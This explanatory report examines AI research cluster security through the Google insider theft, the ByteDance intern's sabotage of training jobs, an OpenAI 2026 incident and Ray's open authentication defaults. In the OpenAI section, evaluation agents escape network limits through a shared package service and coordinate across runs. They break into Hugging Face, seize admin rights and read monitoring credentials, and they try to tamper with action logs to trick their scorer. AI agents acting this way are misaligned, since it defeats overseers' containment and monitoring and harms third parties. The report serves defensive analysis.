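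The logs were less reliable for identifying the right person. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it look as though he was there. The indictment describes an alert for employees whose badge scans and network logins come from different places, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch, and neither account explains why.

The biggest failure was in reading the logs. Each day, Google's system for recording activity on employees' computers collects about three trillion data points, and another program records six million uploads and downloads. Spending ten seconds on each upload or download would take about 2,100 people a full working day, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones. A member of Google's security team testified that Ding's way of copying removed the details the software relied on, such as a document's author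 and original folder.

On December 8, Google had a second chance to find Ding's earlier uploads. The investigator knew about the 66 files, some of which contained information about employees, and the company suspected that Ding might be planning to recruit colleagues. A search of his full history that day would have revealed the earlier uploads three weeks sooner and might have prevented further harm. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he did this after Google had closed the case.

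Such a search would have taken fairly little work. If Google had about 180,000 employees, six million transfers a day averages 33 per person, or roughly 19,000 for one person over those 19 months. A program can sort that many by destination in seconds, and an investigator could look through the transfers to personal accounts in an afternoon. AI models can also read far more of the logs than people could, though this takes computing power. Somebody still has to act on what the models find, and OpenAI missed alerts during its own incident in July 2026. A rule that any confirmed upload to a personal account triggers a search of that employee's whole history would probably have caught Ding on December 8.

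## Two incidents tested against the five controls

Linwei Ding copied Google's files and left the originals intact. In two other incidents, the harm happened on research clusters and included changes to what was stored or running there. An intern was responsible for the first, at ByteDance in 2024, and AI agents were responsible for the second, at OpenAI in 2026.

The OpenAI incident is much better documented, because OpenAI published a long technical report. ByteDance confirmed a few facts about its incident, and almost everything else comes from the intern or from former colleagues who accuse him.

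### What ByteDance confirmed and what it denied

In October 2024, messages in several WeChat groups claimed that an intern had inserted destructive code into a leading technology company's model training. They put the damage at more than 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars. On October 19, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, confirmed part of the story, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. The company said an intern on its commercialisation technology team had maliciously interfered with the team's model training. It said it had dismissed him in August and told his university and its industry partners.

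ByteDance denied that the interference had affected its online services or any other commercial project. According to Wu's report for TechNode, it also called the figures for GPUs and losses exaggerated, but gave none of its own. The closest figure to an official estimate is the 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) it later demanded in court, far below the rumoured sums.

### The dispute over method and duration

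Wu cites a report by the news site Jiemian that the intern exploited a weakness in Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to put harmful code into models the team shared. ByteDance's internal notice of November 5, 2024 was vaguer. iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) summarises it as saying that the intern wrote and altered code to attack the team's training jobs because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources.

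An unsigned report from December 2024, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, goes much further. It alleges that he changed PyTorch, a library that most AI training code depends on, inside the containers his colleagues used. It also accuses him of stopping their jobs, altering their trained models and hiding a backdoor in checkpoints.

The intern, Tian Keyu, gave his version in a podcast on October 12, 2026. He admitted using a program written by GPT to stall or stop another intern's jobs. He said the other intern had been taking people's GPUs and stopping their work, and that complaints to the team's leader had achieved nothing. He denied poisoning any model or touching anyone else's experiments. Former colleagues published a rebuttal the same day, some under their own names.

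| Account | Period | What he interfered with |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's internal notice | June to July 2024 | The team's research training jobs |
| Former colleagues | March to July 30, 2024 | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |
| Tian | About ten days, roughly five times | One other intern's jobs |

The colleagues' account is one-sided, and Tian had not publicly answered its details by mid-October 2026. But it is the most specific of the three accounts, and its named witnesses were in a position to know. iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked three of the witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on Goku, ByteDance's video generation project. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) counts five named witnesses. ByteDance's dates are hard to reconcile with Tian's ten days, but they don't support a start in March either.

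### How the team found the cause

LlamaGen was a small image generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs. Goku was much larger, with jobs running across about a hundred machines. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which retells the colleagues' account, reports that Goku's training at first broke down every two or three days and later every two or three hours. One machine would fail while the other 99 ran normally, but it would pass every test when engineers checked it alone. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked on the problem in shifts around the clock.

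On July 30, someone checking one of these machines happened to notice that its container had an unofficial copy of PyTorch. The login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owners had logged in. Tian told a manager that he had logged in to study the code. The next day, the team found files in his personal directory that seemed to explain months of faults.

ByteDance sued him in Beijing's Haidian District court in November 2024. It asked for the 8 million yuan, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (TechNode, 2024). The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology.

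Reports differ on whether he also loses his wages. Bloomberg interpreted the ruling to mean that he does, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), while Tian says the 500,000 yuan roughly equals his wages plus legal costs. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

### The five controls at ByteDance

ByteDance has not published how it configured the team's cluster, so any test of its controls relies heavily on what the former colleagues have said. But some conclusions hold even if Tian's version is right. He says his program got into another intern's job and stalled or stopped it. Ordinary separation between users should have prevented that. Either he had more rights than his work required, or he and the other intern ran jobs under the same account.

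Job isolation was therefore too weak by either account. Refusing logins from anyone without a job on the machine, as Slurm's add-on does, would have kept him off Goku's machines unless the scheduler placed one of his jobs there. Giving each user a whole node would have prevented that sharing. Neither measure would have protected files that several projects loaded from shared storage.

LlamaGen depended on such files. According to Huxiu, the project kept its processed text data on storage that the whole group shared, and its lead researcher spent weeks checking training settings and looking for storage faults. Training recovered only after he downloaded a fresh copy of the original model from Hugging Face, bypassed the shared storage and locked the permissions on his copy. If that account is accurate, tighter access permissions stopped the harm, although he thought he was working around a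 faulty disk.

Access permissions also failed on the machines. Huxiu says Tian's login exceeded his authority, which suggests that ByteDance had a rule about who should use the machine but no technical barrier to enforce it. An unnamed industry insider told Yicai that the incident exposed a lack of permission isolation, but that person may have known about the cluster only from news reports.

Commit permissions and code review may both have worked perfectly without making any difference. According to the unsigned 2024 report, Git did not track the changes to the PyTorch code because they were made inside containers. A harmful function aimed at LlamaGen may be an exception, since Huxiu reports that the team later found it while rereading old commits. A careful review could have caught that change, if one had been required.

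A check at launch, like Google's, would have blocked a container whose contents didn't match the approved version, but it would miss edits to a container that was already running. To cover that case, a lab can make installed libraries read-only inside the container, or rebuild the container from the approved version at every restart. Goku restarted every few hours, so rebuilding each time would have quickly removed many of the changes.

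The audit log was the control that worked, though very late. The login records covered the right machine and pointed to one person. They could not show what he did after logging in, so his explanation that he was studying code remained possible until the team found the files. A log of changes to installed libraries would have been stronger evidence. Huxiu reports that some of the files were designed to hide changes from automated checks, so such a log would have to record each change as it happened and send it to another system.

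Nobody had a reason to read the login records while the faults looked like hardware problems. An alert for logins to another project's machine might have exposed the intruder weeks earlier. It would also have gone off whenever a colleague logged in to help, so someone would have had to ask many people about legitimate logins.

The former colleagues say Tian attended the debugging meetings and changed his code in response to what he heard there. Posts that Fortune (2024) described had made a similar accusation two years earlier. Whether or not the accusation is true, a team that suspects tampering should have someone outside the group examine the logs, and should not discuss the findings in a chat that suspects can read.

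### How OpenAI's agents got out

OpenAI tests how good its unreleased models are at hacking by having them attempt security exercises as agents. It switches off some of its usual safeguards for these tests to measure the models' full ability. Each run had its own container, and network controls were meant to keep the agents off the internet, although some other workloads had filtered access to it.

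OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the weak point in the internal package mirror from which the agents got their software. By design, many workloads used the same credential to reach the mirror. This credential also let agents leave files there without exploiting any flaw, and agents in other runs could read those files even though the runs had separate containers.

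In May 2026, agents in different runs began to exchange information through the package service. They also used it to get past the network limits.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Wrote a first file to the package service | |
| May 12 | Began leaving requests for agents in other runs | |
| May 26 | Had reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent exchanging information and using the internet without permission |
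| June 26 | Gained administrator rights over the service | |
| June 27 | | Received an alert and traced it to a security evaluation; on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| July 4–5 | Used the service so heavily that it went down | Found that agents had administrator rights, and took the service offline |
| July 6–7 | | Brought up a rebuilt service without the shared credential, then resumed security evaluations |
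| July 8 | Reached the internet again and resumed their exchanges | |
| July 11–13 | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | |
| July 17 | | Asked Hugging Face, which had disclosed a break-in the day before, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| July 19 | Took control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Received an alert and began stopping the evaluations |
| July 20–21 | | Connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and then the public |

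The late-May observation came about six and a half weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the June 27 alert came two weeks before. OpenAI says even on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know that agents were communicating through the service or why it mattered. They repaired a compromised service and let the evaluations continue.

On July 19, agents did much of the damage to OpenAI's own infrastructure after an alert went off at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained root access on a node and administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster. OpenAI says the agents' activity on its infrastructure was separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but it set off the alert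 that finally led to containment.

### The clean-up and the promised changes

In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on the package service and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to communicate. OpenAI started fully rebuilding the compromised cluster, including its managed Kubernetes environment, database and storage. It blocked the evaluation from running and later removed the package service from that research environment.

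The earlier clean-up missed material that previous runs had left in a part of the service anyone could read. On July 19, agents powered by a different model used that material to regain administrator rights. Rebuilding a service closes old routes into it, but responders also have to find and cancel every credential an intruder may have copied or created.

OpenAI announced changes to three of the areas that had failed:

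- **Isolation.** High-risk or untrusted model code has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- **Egress.** Research clusters may contact only approved destinations. High-risk jobs may not reach the internet even indirectly, except through a cached service for specific tasks. Two independent layers enforce the limits, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, and jobs should not be able to change either.
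- **Monitoring.** All research environments get the same minimum monitoring of identity, network and cluster administration activity. OpenAI is also adding sensors on the nodes, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and a tool to halt all evaluations of a given type.

OpenAI also now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity that triggered a serious alert if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On June 27 the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it, so this rule addresses the failure more directly than any new sensor does.

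The company says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This claim is plausible but made in hindsight. Staff already had a warning two weeks before the break-in, so detecting the activity earlier would not have helped unless somebody had stopped the run.

### What the outside reviews leave open

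OpenAI asked two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the agents' behaviour. They found 1,200 agents communicating through the package service, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce an answer to any exercise and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. They disagree with the common explanation, which OpenAI also gives, that the agents were looking for solutions to their exercises. The agents' effort to learn about the scorer included a large project to tamper with the records of their own actions. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see.

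OpenAI asked the reviewers to cover only July 7 to July 13. That period excludes the late-May observation, the June 27 alert, the July 5 discovery and the July 19 alert. The review is therefore useful for understanding what the agents did, but it was not set up to judge how OpenAI handled the warnings.

Forlini concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because the company learned of the break-in a week late. She also notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt it gave the agents, contains no code and is less technical than Hugging Face's account. The prompt would help explain why the agents behaved as they did, but outsiders would learn little about the cluster from it.

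OpenAI also omits details that matter more for the five controls. It doesn't say why on-call staff thought the June 27 run could continue, what the internal team did with its observation in May, or how many workloads shared the credential. The company acknowledges that some early signs could have led to a faster response and says it is still reviewing its procedures.

### The five controls at OpenAI

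Job isolation was in place and helped somewhat. On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but the network controls still blocked it from reaching the internet directly. It then got out through the package service. Better isolation between the container and the node would have helped on July 19, but it could not have closed the route through the package service, which every job needed.

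The cluster also had access permissions, but the shared credential weakened them. OpenAI calls it a "reader" credential in its timeline, yet agents could use it to leave files for each other. Most jobs only needed to download packages. With a separate read-only credential for each run, agents would have had to find a flaw before they could exchange anything.

Separate credentials alone would probably not have stopped the agents from exchanging information. OpenAI removed the shared credential on July 6, but the exchanges resumed two days later because the rebuilt service still let one run leave something that another could read. A safer design would give each run its own copy of the service or a read-only version. That costs more to operate, and a flaw in the software could still give agents a way out.

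Commit permissions and code review mattered little here, because the agents acted through live commands and didn't need to change OpenAI's repositories. But the package service supplied code to other jobs, so changing its contents could affect them in some of the same ways as changing a shared branch. Agents got the service to store an altered container under a trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran the container. A launch check would have refused it despite the trusted name.

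The closest equivalent to code review for an agent is a second model that reviews each risky command before it runs. OpenAI offers this in its coding product, Codex, but had not applied it to these evaluations. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested. A lab measuring a model's full hacking ability may not want to block those actions inside the exercise, but it could still block any that reach outside.

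The audit logs let OpenAI reconstruct events almost to the minute, and the agents' attempts to alter them apparently failed. But by July 19 agents had obtained credentials for the monitoring sensors, so the separation between the agents and the logs may not have lasted much longer. Staff also got warnings from the records. They noticed the activity in May, investigated it in June and found a serious compromise in early July, but did not stop the evaluations for good until July 20.

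### Missing controls, shared weak points and missed warnings

ByteDance's main problem was probably missing controls. An intern could log in to another project's machines, change files that other people depended on and alter installed code without anyone checking the changes. A few restrictions that other clusters already use would have prevented much of this. ByteDance has not described its settings, so some of these restrictions may have existed and Tian may have got around them.

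OpenAI had more controls, but its isolation between runs, network limits and access permissions all depended on the package service only handing out packages. Once agents could write to the service and send traffic through it, all three weakened together. ByteDance had a smaller version of this problem. Its commit permissions and code review covered only the repository, so a change inside a container bypassed both.

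OpenAI also failed to act on clear warnings. ByteDance's warnings were less clear because the symptoms looked like ordinary faults. LlamaGen recovered after its lead researcher stopped using the shared storage, and somebody should have followed up on that clue. But an engineer in that position would naturally be glad the problem had gone away and return to the research.

The easiest fix at ByteDance would probably have been to restrict logins and make shared files read-only for most people. At OpenAI, it would have been to pause the run on June 27 until somebody understood what the agents were doing, which required no new technology.

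| Control | Incident | Was it present? | Could it have stopped the harm? | Could it have revealed the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job isolation | ByteDance | Too weak on either side's account | Yes for other people's machines, no for shared files | Only if blocked logins raised an alert |
| Job isolation | OpenAI | Yes, but runs shared a package service | Partly; it could not close a route that jobs needed | Partly, through blocked attempts to reach the internet |
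| Access permissions | ByteDance | Apparently a rule without a barrier | Yes, for most of the alleged tampering | Partly, if refused requests raised an alert |
| Access permissions | OpenAI | Yes, but many workloads shared one credential | Partly; separate read-only credentials would have made it harder | Partly; separate credentials would have shown which run acted |
| Commit permissions | ByteDance | Unknown | No, for changes inside containers | No |
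| Commit permissions | OpenAI | Not reported; hardly relevant | No | No |
| Code review | ByteDance | Unknown | Perhaps for one early change; otherwise only with checks on running code | The same |
| Code review | OpenAI | Not reported; no automatic review of agents' commands | Probably, if a second model had blocked risky commands | Yes, according to OpenAI's later experiments |
| Audit log | ByteDance | Yes, at least for logins | Only if someone had read it earlier | Yes, and it pointed to one person on July 30 |
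| Audit log | OpenAI | Yes, with alerts | Yes, if staff had stopped the run on June 27 | Yes, several times before the break-in |

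## Why cluster software ships with open settings

Labs choose some of their clusters' weak settings but inherit others from the software they install. Slurm ships with its memory and device limits off, for example, and Kubernetes lets every pod contact every other. Vendors who leave settings open usually rely on some version of an argument with four premises:

1. The cluster sits inside a trusted network.
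2. Its users trust one another.
3. Security belongs to the layer around the software.
4. A strict default would break existing work.

Anyscale, which develops Ray, has relied on all four. Ray is a framework for spreading a Python program over many machines. It is a good test of the argument because attackers exploited its open default from at least September 2023 to November 2025.

A Ray cluster has a head node that coordinates the work and worker nodes that do most of it. The head node hosts a dashboard and a web service where researchers can submit jobs. Before November 2025, the service couldn't check who was submitting a job, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run any command on the cluster. Oligo Security, which sells tools for protecting running software, noted in 2024 that Anyscale listed Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users.

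### The trusted network

If only approved machines can reach a cluster, a login check inside it adds fairly little. Ray's nodes also exchange messages constantly to share memory, collect logs and confirm that they are still running, and every check on those messages could fail during a long run. A lab with a well-run firewall could reasonably decide that the firewall is enough. Ray's security guide says the software "expects to run in a safe network environment", so an administrator who puts it on the open internet is going against the guide.

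Many people put Ray on the open internet. In March 2024 Oligo reported finding hundreds of hijacked Ray clusters. The earliest sign of an attack dated from September 5, 2023, almost three months before the flaw became public. The intruders mostly mined cryptocurrency, but the clusters also exposed SSH keys, database passwords and tokens for OpenAI and Hugging Face. With some of the Hugging Face tokens, a thief could have overwritten a company's models.

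Two of Oligo's researchers, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, described a second campaign that used Ray's normal features throughout:

1. The attackers sent Ray services across the internet a job whose only command was to contact a server they were watching. Every cluster that ran the job revealed its address.
2. They read the error messages in each cluster's job history and corrected their programs until they worked.
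3. They used Ray's own scheduler to start a program on every node.
4. They limited themselves to about 60% of the processors to avoid notice. On one cluster the dashboard showed 0% GPU use while a hidden program was mining on the GPUs.

One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand nodes. Elsewhere, a server gave the attackers access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets.

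A cluster that doesn't face the internet can also be at risk. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a separate Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, describes the attack on Anyscale's behalf. A researcher running Ray on a laptop opens a malicious web page in Firefox or Safari. A script on the page disguises its request so that Ray doesn't detect that it came from a browser. The script also makes the browser treat the attacker's site and the laptop's Ray service as the same site. It can then submit a job, which runs on the laptop.

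A firewall doesn't block the request, because the request starts on a machine inside it. Saglam advises users to draw the boundary tightly, since every machine inside it is in effect authorised to submit work. The agents that took over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026 also started from inside the company's network.

### Users who trust one another

Members of a research team already share code, data and GPUs. Anyone allowed to submit a Ray job can run any program on the cluster, so restricting what else they can do there achieves little. Anyscale fixed a bug that let people run commands by sending the dashboard malformed web addresses, but argued in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that the bug gave nobody new powers, because the same people could have submitted the same commands as a job.

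That argument is convincing for three colleagues with one machine, but much less so for a large lab. Suppose each account has a 1% chance per year of theft or serious misuse, independently of the others. The chance of at least one incident is then about 3% with three accounts and about 95% with 300. Trust also doesn't prevent accidents, and it can be misplaced even within a team, as when the ByteDance intern disrupted his own team's training.

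Ray's developers recommend separate clusters for work that needs isolation, because Ray doesn't try to keep jobs apart within one cluster or control what each developer may do there. The advice is sound, but separate clusters reduce the savings that led labs to pool their GPUs, because one team can't use another's idle cluster until someone reassigns the machines.

### The layer around the software

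Anyscale has defended this premise most fully. It argued in 2023 that Ray's whole purpose is to run code sent over the network, so the security boundary has to lie outside the cluster. It also feared that a built-in login would give users only "the facade of security" and lead them to neglect their firewalls.

Leaving access control to an outer layer also has practical advantages. A cluster may run dozens of programs, and if each one keeps its own list of users, somebody will eventually forget to remove a departing employee from one of them. A single identity service and a single set of network rules, both run by specialists, are easier to get right. Some platforms provide this outer layer. Version 3.0 of OpenShift AI, Red Hat's platform for AI work, puts network restrictions around Ray clusters by default.

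Open settings leave a cluster exposed when nobody secures the network around it. In *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster*, a forum user running Ray 2.6 on a few GPU machines worried that any computer could execute code on them. A firewall rule might have helped, but the user lacked the root access needed to set one. Kubernetes lets pods connect to each other by default, so a Ray cluster running on it may have no barrier in either Ray or the network unless an administrator adds one.

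Some of Ray's instructions made this worse. Oligo found that the official guide to running Ray on Kubernetes encouraged people to make the dashboard accept connections on every network the machine belonged to. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability* quotes Neil Carpenter of the security company Orca, who argued that a service without a login could at least block outside networks by default. Ray could have done this without accounts or tokens, though some researchers would have had to connect through an encrypted SSH tunnel, which Ray's developers now recommend anyway.

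Anyscale's paid service already had authentication on, as the company pointed out in *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024). This suggests that the company saw value in a login check when it was responsible for the clusters. It doesn't refute the company's argument, because customers connect to a hosted service from outside and Anyscale controls the whole system.

### The dispute over flaw numbers

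Security researchers give each publicly known software flaw a CVE number, so that scanning tools can look for it and administrators know when to upgrade. Ray's missing authentication received the number CVE-2023-48022 in November 2023, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, carries the label "Disputed" and records Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in Google's database of open-source flaws, still had that label in October 2026.

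The "disputed" label made the flaw easier to miss. According to Oligo, many scanners ignore disputed flaws, and industry experts it spoke to hadn't heard of this one. Administrators who did know about it had no fixed version to install.

Ray 2.52 introduced authentication but left it off by default, and the security company VulnCheck issued a second CVE number for that default. Its advisory, *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, gave the default a severity score of 9.3. NVD received the number on November 26, 2025, and VulnCheck marked it rejected on December 2 at the request of MITRE, which helps run the CVE programme. According to the record, the open default was not a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model", and the new number conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.

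The second reason is fair, since two numbers for closely related problems can confuse people. The first is more worrying. A vendor can keep an open default from counting as a flaw by declaring its product suitable only for trusted networks, regardless of how people use it. The CVE programme does have to consider intended use to some extent, because otherwise every tool that runs commands would count as a flaw. But an administrator mainly wants to know whether strangers can run code on the cluster, and that doesn't depend on what the vendor intended.

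### Breaking existing work

By Oligo's account, Anyscale accepted that Ray should eventually have an authorisation feature but postponed it because it was complex and might break existing uses. The change has taken about three years so far:

| Date | Change to Ray |
|---|---|
| November 30, 2023 | Anyscale promises authentication in a future release |
| November 26, 2025 | Version 2.52 adds token authentication, off by default |
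| October 2, 2026 | Version 2.59 turns it on for local clusters |
| Not yet released on November 29, 2026 | Version 2.61 turns it on for every cluster |

Users had to opt in to Ray's token-based authentication by setting an environment variable. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), which announced the feature, called it "an opt-out to ease migration", but Saglam described it as opt-in the following August.

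Ray 2.61 already has documentation, but on November 29 PyPI, the public index of Python packages, still listed 2.60.1 as the newest release. According to Ray's documentation for released versions, a head node that an administrator starts by hand turns on authentication only if it finds a token. Otherwise it starts without authentication and logs a warning. Many clusters with several machines therefore remain open even on the latest release.

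The worry about broken jobs is justified. Suppose a researcher using Ray 2.59 runs a small test on one machine, and Ray saves a token in her home directory. A week later she starts a larger cluster from the same account with her usual script. The head node finds the token and turns authentication on. Unless she has also set the environment variable, the workers don't use the token and can't join the cluster, even though the same script worked before the test.

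Version 2.61 removes this inconsistency but will disrupt more people. Every node and every program that connects to the cluster, including the monitoring systems that collect its performance figures, will need the same token. Starting a head node by hand will fail without a token. A nightly job on a machine that nobody has updated could stop working.

Waiting makes the change harder, because people keep writing scripts that assume an open cluster. The staged rollout shows that a vendor can warn users, start with the simplest cases and offer a way to opt out. Anyscale could probably have started the rollout much sooner. The second hijacking campaign happened while users were still waiting for the feature Anyscale had promised in 2023.

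### What one shared token leaves open

In both hijacking campaigns, the attackers submitted jobs to services that required no credentials, so requiring a token would have blocked their way in. But a token adds little control over people who already have access. Ray's documentation for 2.61 describes a single token that all of a cluster's nodes and users share, so the token can't identify which person or agent submitted a job.

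By default, Ray stores its authentication token as plain text in the user's home directory, where a coding agent running under that user's account can read it. Ray also sends the token unencrypted unless the lab adds encryption. The token never expires and stays the same for as long as the cluster runs. If one of 30 users leaves, the lab has to stop the cluster, create a new token, and distribute it to every node and the other 29 users to revoke their former colleague's access. A lab in the middle of a long training run would be tempted to put this off.

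Labs that run Ray on Kubernetes have a better option, which is to use Kubernetes' role-based permissions for authentication. Chen, Jiang and colleagues report that 2026 releases of KubeRay, the tool that manages Ray clusters on Kubernetes, support this. It should let a lab give people different rights and remove one person's access without replacing everyone's token, provided that users don't all share the same service account.

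### Why old defaults persist

A safer default in a new release doesn't change existing clusters. Many clusters start from a configuration file that somebody else wrote. Oligo found that public templates for installing Ray in the cloud exposed the dashboard on every network connection and often used versions with known bugs. Anyone who copied a template also copied those settings, probably without noticing.

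The same could happen with the new opt-out. To run version 2.61 without authentication, an administrator has to set `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled` on every node and for every program that connects. The easiest way to do that is to put the line in a shared script or container image. If someone adds it to fix a failed job, every later project that uses that script or image will also run without authentication.

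Teams also avoid upgrades that might break their jobs or change their results, so they often pin the version of each library they use. CVE-2025-62593 had been patched for almost nine months when CISA warned that attackers were exploiting it. Saglam advised users to look for old copies of Ray in container images, automated test systems, long-lived notebook environments and the files that record pinned versions.

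Managed services can close open settings, but they can also prolong the problem if customers wrongly assume the provider has already closed them. Anyscale turned authentication on for its own customers, and Red Hat supplies network restrictions, but CoreWeave leaves its customers to restrict direct logins to compute nodes. On Kubernetes, Ray's management tool can create and distribute authentication tokens automatically, but only if the user asks it to, so even this simple option can go unused.

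There appears to be no public survey of how often GPU cluster administrators change the defaults, and the indirect evidence is weak. Download figures on pepy.tech's *ray* page show that versions 2.53 to 2.58 accounted for more than half of Ray downloads in about the three months to late October 2026. All of these versions include token authentication but leave it off by default. Version 2.56.1 had 14% of downloads, compared with 5.3% for the newer 2.58.0. This suggests that many users are slow to upgrade, but it doesn't show how many turned authentication on. Automated systems also inflate the figures by downloading the same version repeatedly.

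Counts of exposed servers vary widely. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) found 315 affected machines worldwide on March 28, 2024, while Oligo reported thousands that month. In November 2025 Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. Some of these were decoys set up by security researchers, and only some of the rest were confirmed as vulnerable or hijacked. None of these counts includes clusters behind a firewall, where most large AI labs presumably keep theirs. The counts show that many people left Ray open to the internet, but not what share of administrators did.

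## Why labs leave the controls loose: cost, speed and culture

Vendors' defaults explain why a cluster starts out open, but not why it is still open two years later, since an administrator can change many of them in an afternoon. Labs have their own reasons for leaving controls loose, and some are good. Judging those reasons requires knowing how loose the controls are, and there is less public evidence on that than the number of incidents suggests.

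### The evidence from AI companies

Much of the best evidence comes from companies describing their own failures. In its technical report on the 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that the limits on its research containers "balanced security and utility", given how it understood the threat at the time. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it admitted that it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all internal evaluations. It monitored models' written reasoning during many large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not during the evaluations that went wrong.

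Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during security tests, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. All of those cases involved testing by an outside company, Irregular, so they may be better evidence about its test environments than about the labs' own clusters.

Some employees describe worse problems. Harris and Harris (2025) drew on more than 100 interviews for *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report for Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two flaws. The first could give users access to the weights of OpenAI's most valuable model. The company's testers had found the second and recorded it in internal documents and Slack channels. The researcher said that it would have let any employee copy weights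 out undetected, and that security staff and managers had heard about both flaws but left them unaddressed for months.

This is one anonymous account, and Gladstone AI redacted some details. The company also argues for much deeper government involvement in AI, so it has a reason to publicise bad cases. Other researchers told Harris and Harris that security had improved somewhat over the previous year. A year earlier, The Washington Times (2024) reported Gladstone AI's finding that some people were running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision.

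Lisa Thiergart gave a less alarming outside estimate in a talk published by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. She used a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 2 should stop professional hackers who go after easy targets, and level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders. Thiergart guessed that most leading labs were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, but stressed that nobody states this publicly. If she is right, many labs were still building their defences against their own staff.

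Labs seem to manage outsiders' access especially loosely. RUSI, a British defence think tank, held workshops with 39 experts on how labs let outside evaluators test their models. It found no standard procedure for withdrawing access afterwards, so evaluators may keep it indefinitely, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

Most of this evidence is biased towards bad news, because a cluster with careful permissions doesn't produce an incident report and contented employees have little reason to contact investigators. It is also biased in the other direction, because a lab with poor logs may never discover its incidents. Nobody can work out from these accounts what share of labs leave a given control off.

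Several leading labs probably had serious gaps between 2024 and 2026, sometimes alongside strong controls. It is unknown whether those gaps were typical.

### University clusters

Universities reveal more about their clusters, because the people who run them publish papers and ask each other for help on public mailing lists. These sources are biased too, because people who write to a mailing list usually have a problem, and a team that publishes a paper on security probably cares about it more than most teams do.

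A university has less control over its users than a company does. Many are students or visitors who leave after a year or two, and some have accounts at several other centres, which is how the 2020 attack spread across Europe. Theft usually matters less to a university than it does to a company, since researchers mean to publish most of their results anyway, but corrupted results matter just as much.

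Staffing is probably the biggest difference. If GPU time costs $2 an hour, Princeton's 319 GPUs would cost about $5.6 million a year, and one security specialist on $150,000 would add 2.7%. For a company with 10,000 GPUs, a specialist on $500,000 would add only 0.3%. The salaries are assumptions, but the gap would remain large under most others. A small university team may also have to handle accounts, storage, broken nodes and users' questions, so it can take a long time to get to an optional setting that nobody has complained about.

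Companies have more money to recruit security experts. OpenAI hired Palantir's former cyber security chief and put a retired US Army general on its board, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. But hiring experts doesn't guarantee that anybody checks the scheduler's settings, and some research clusters control access very well without a company's budget. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for example, separates users more strictly than any AI company has publicly described doing.

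### A budget for stricter controls

Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs that each cost $2 an hour, all year round:

10,000 GPUs × $2 × 8,760 hours = $175.2 million a year

If stricter controls slow all work by 5%, the company loses about $8.8 million of GPU time a year. An incident that leaves the whole cluster idle for two weeks costs about $6.7 million. If idle GPUs were the only danger, the controls would have to prevent an average of 1.3 such shutdowns a year to pay for themselves. No lab has reported shutdowns nearly that often.

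| GPUs | Price per hour | Slowdown | Yearly cost of slowdown | Cost of two idle weeks | Shutdowns to prevent each year |
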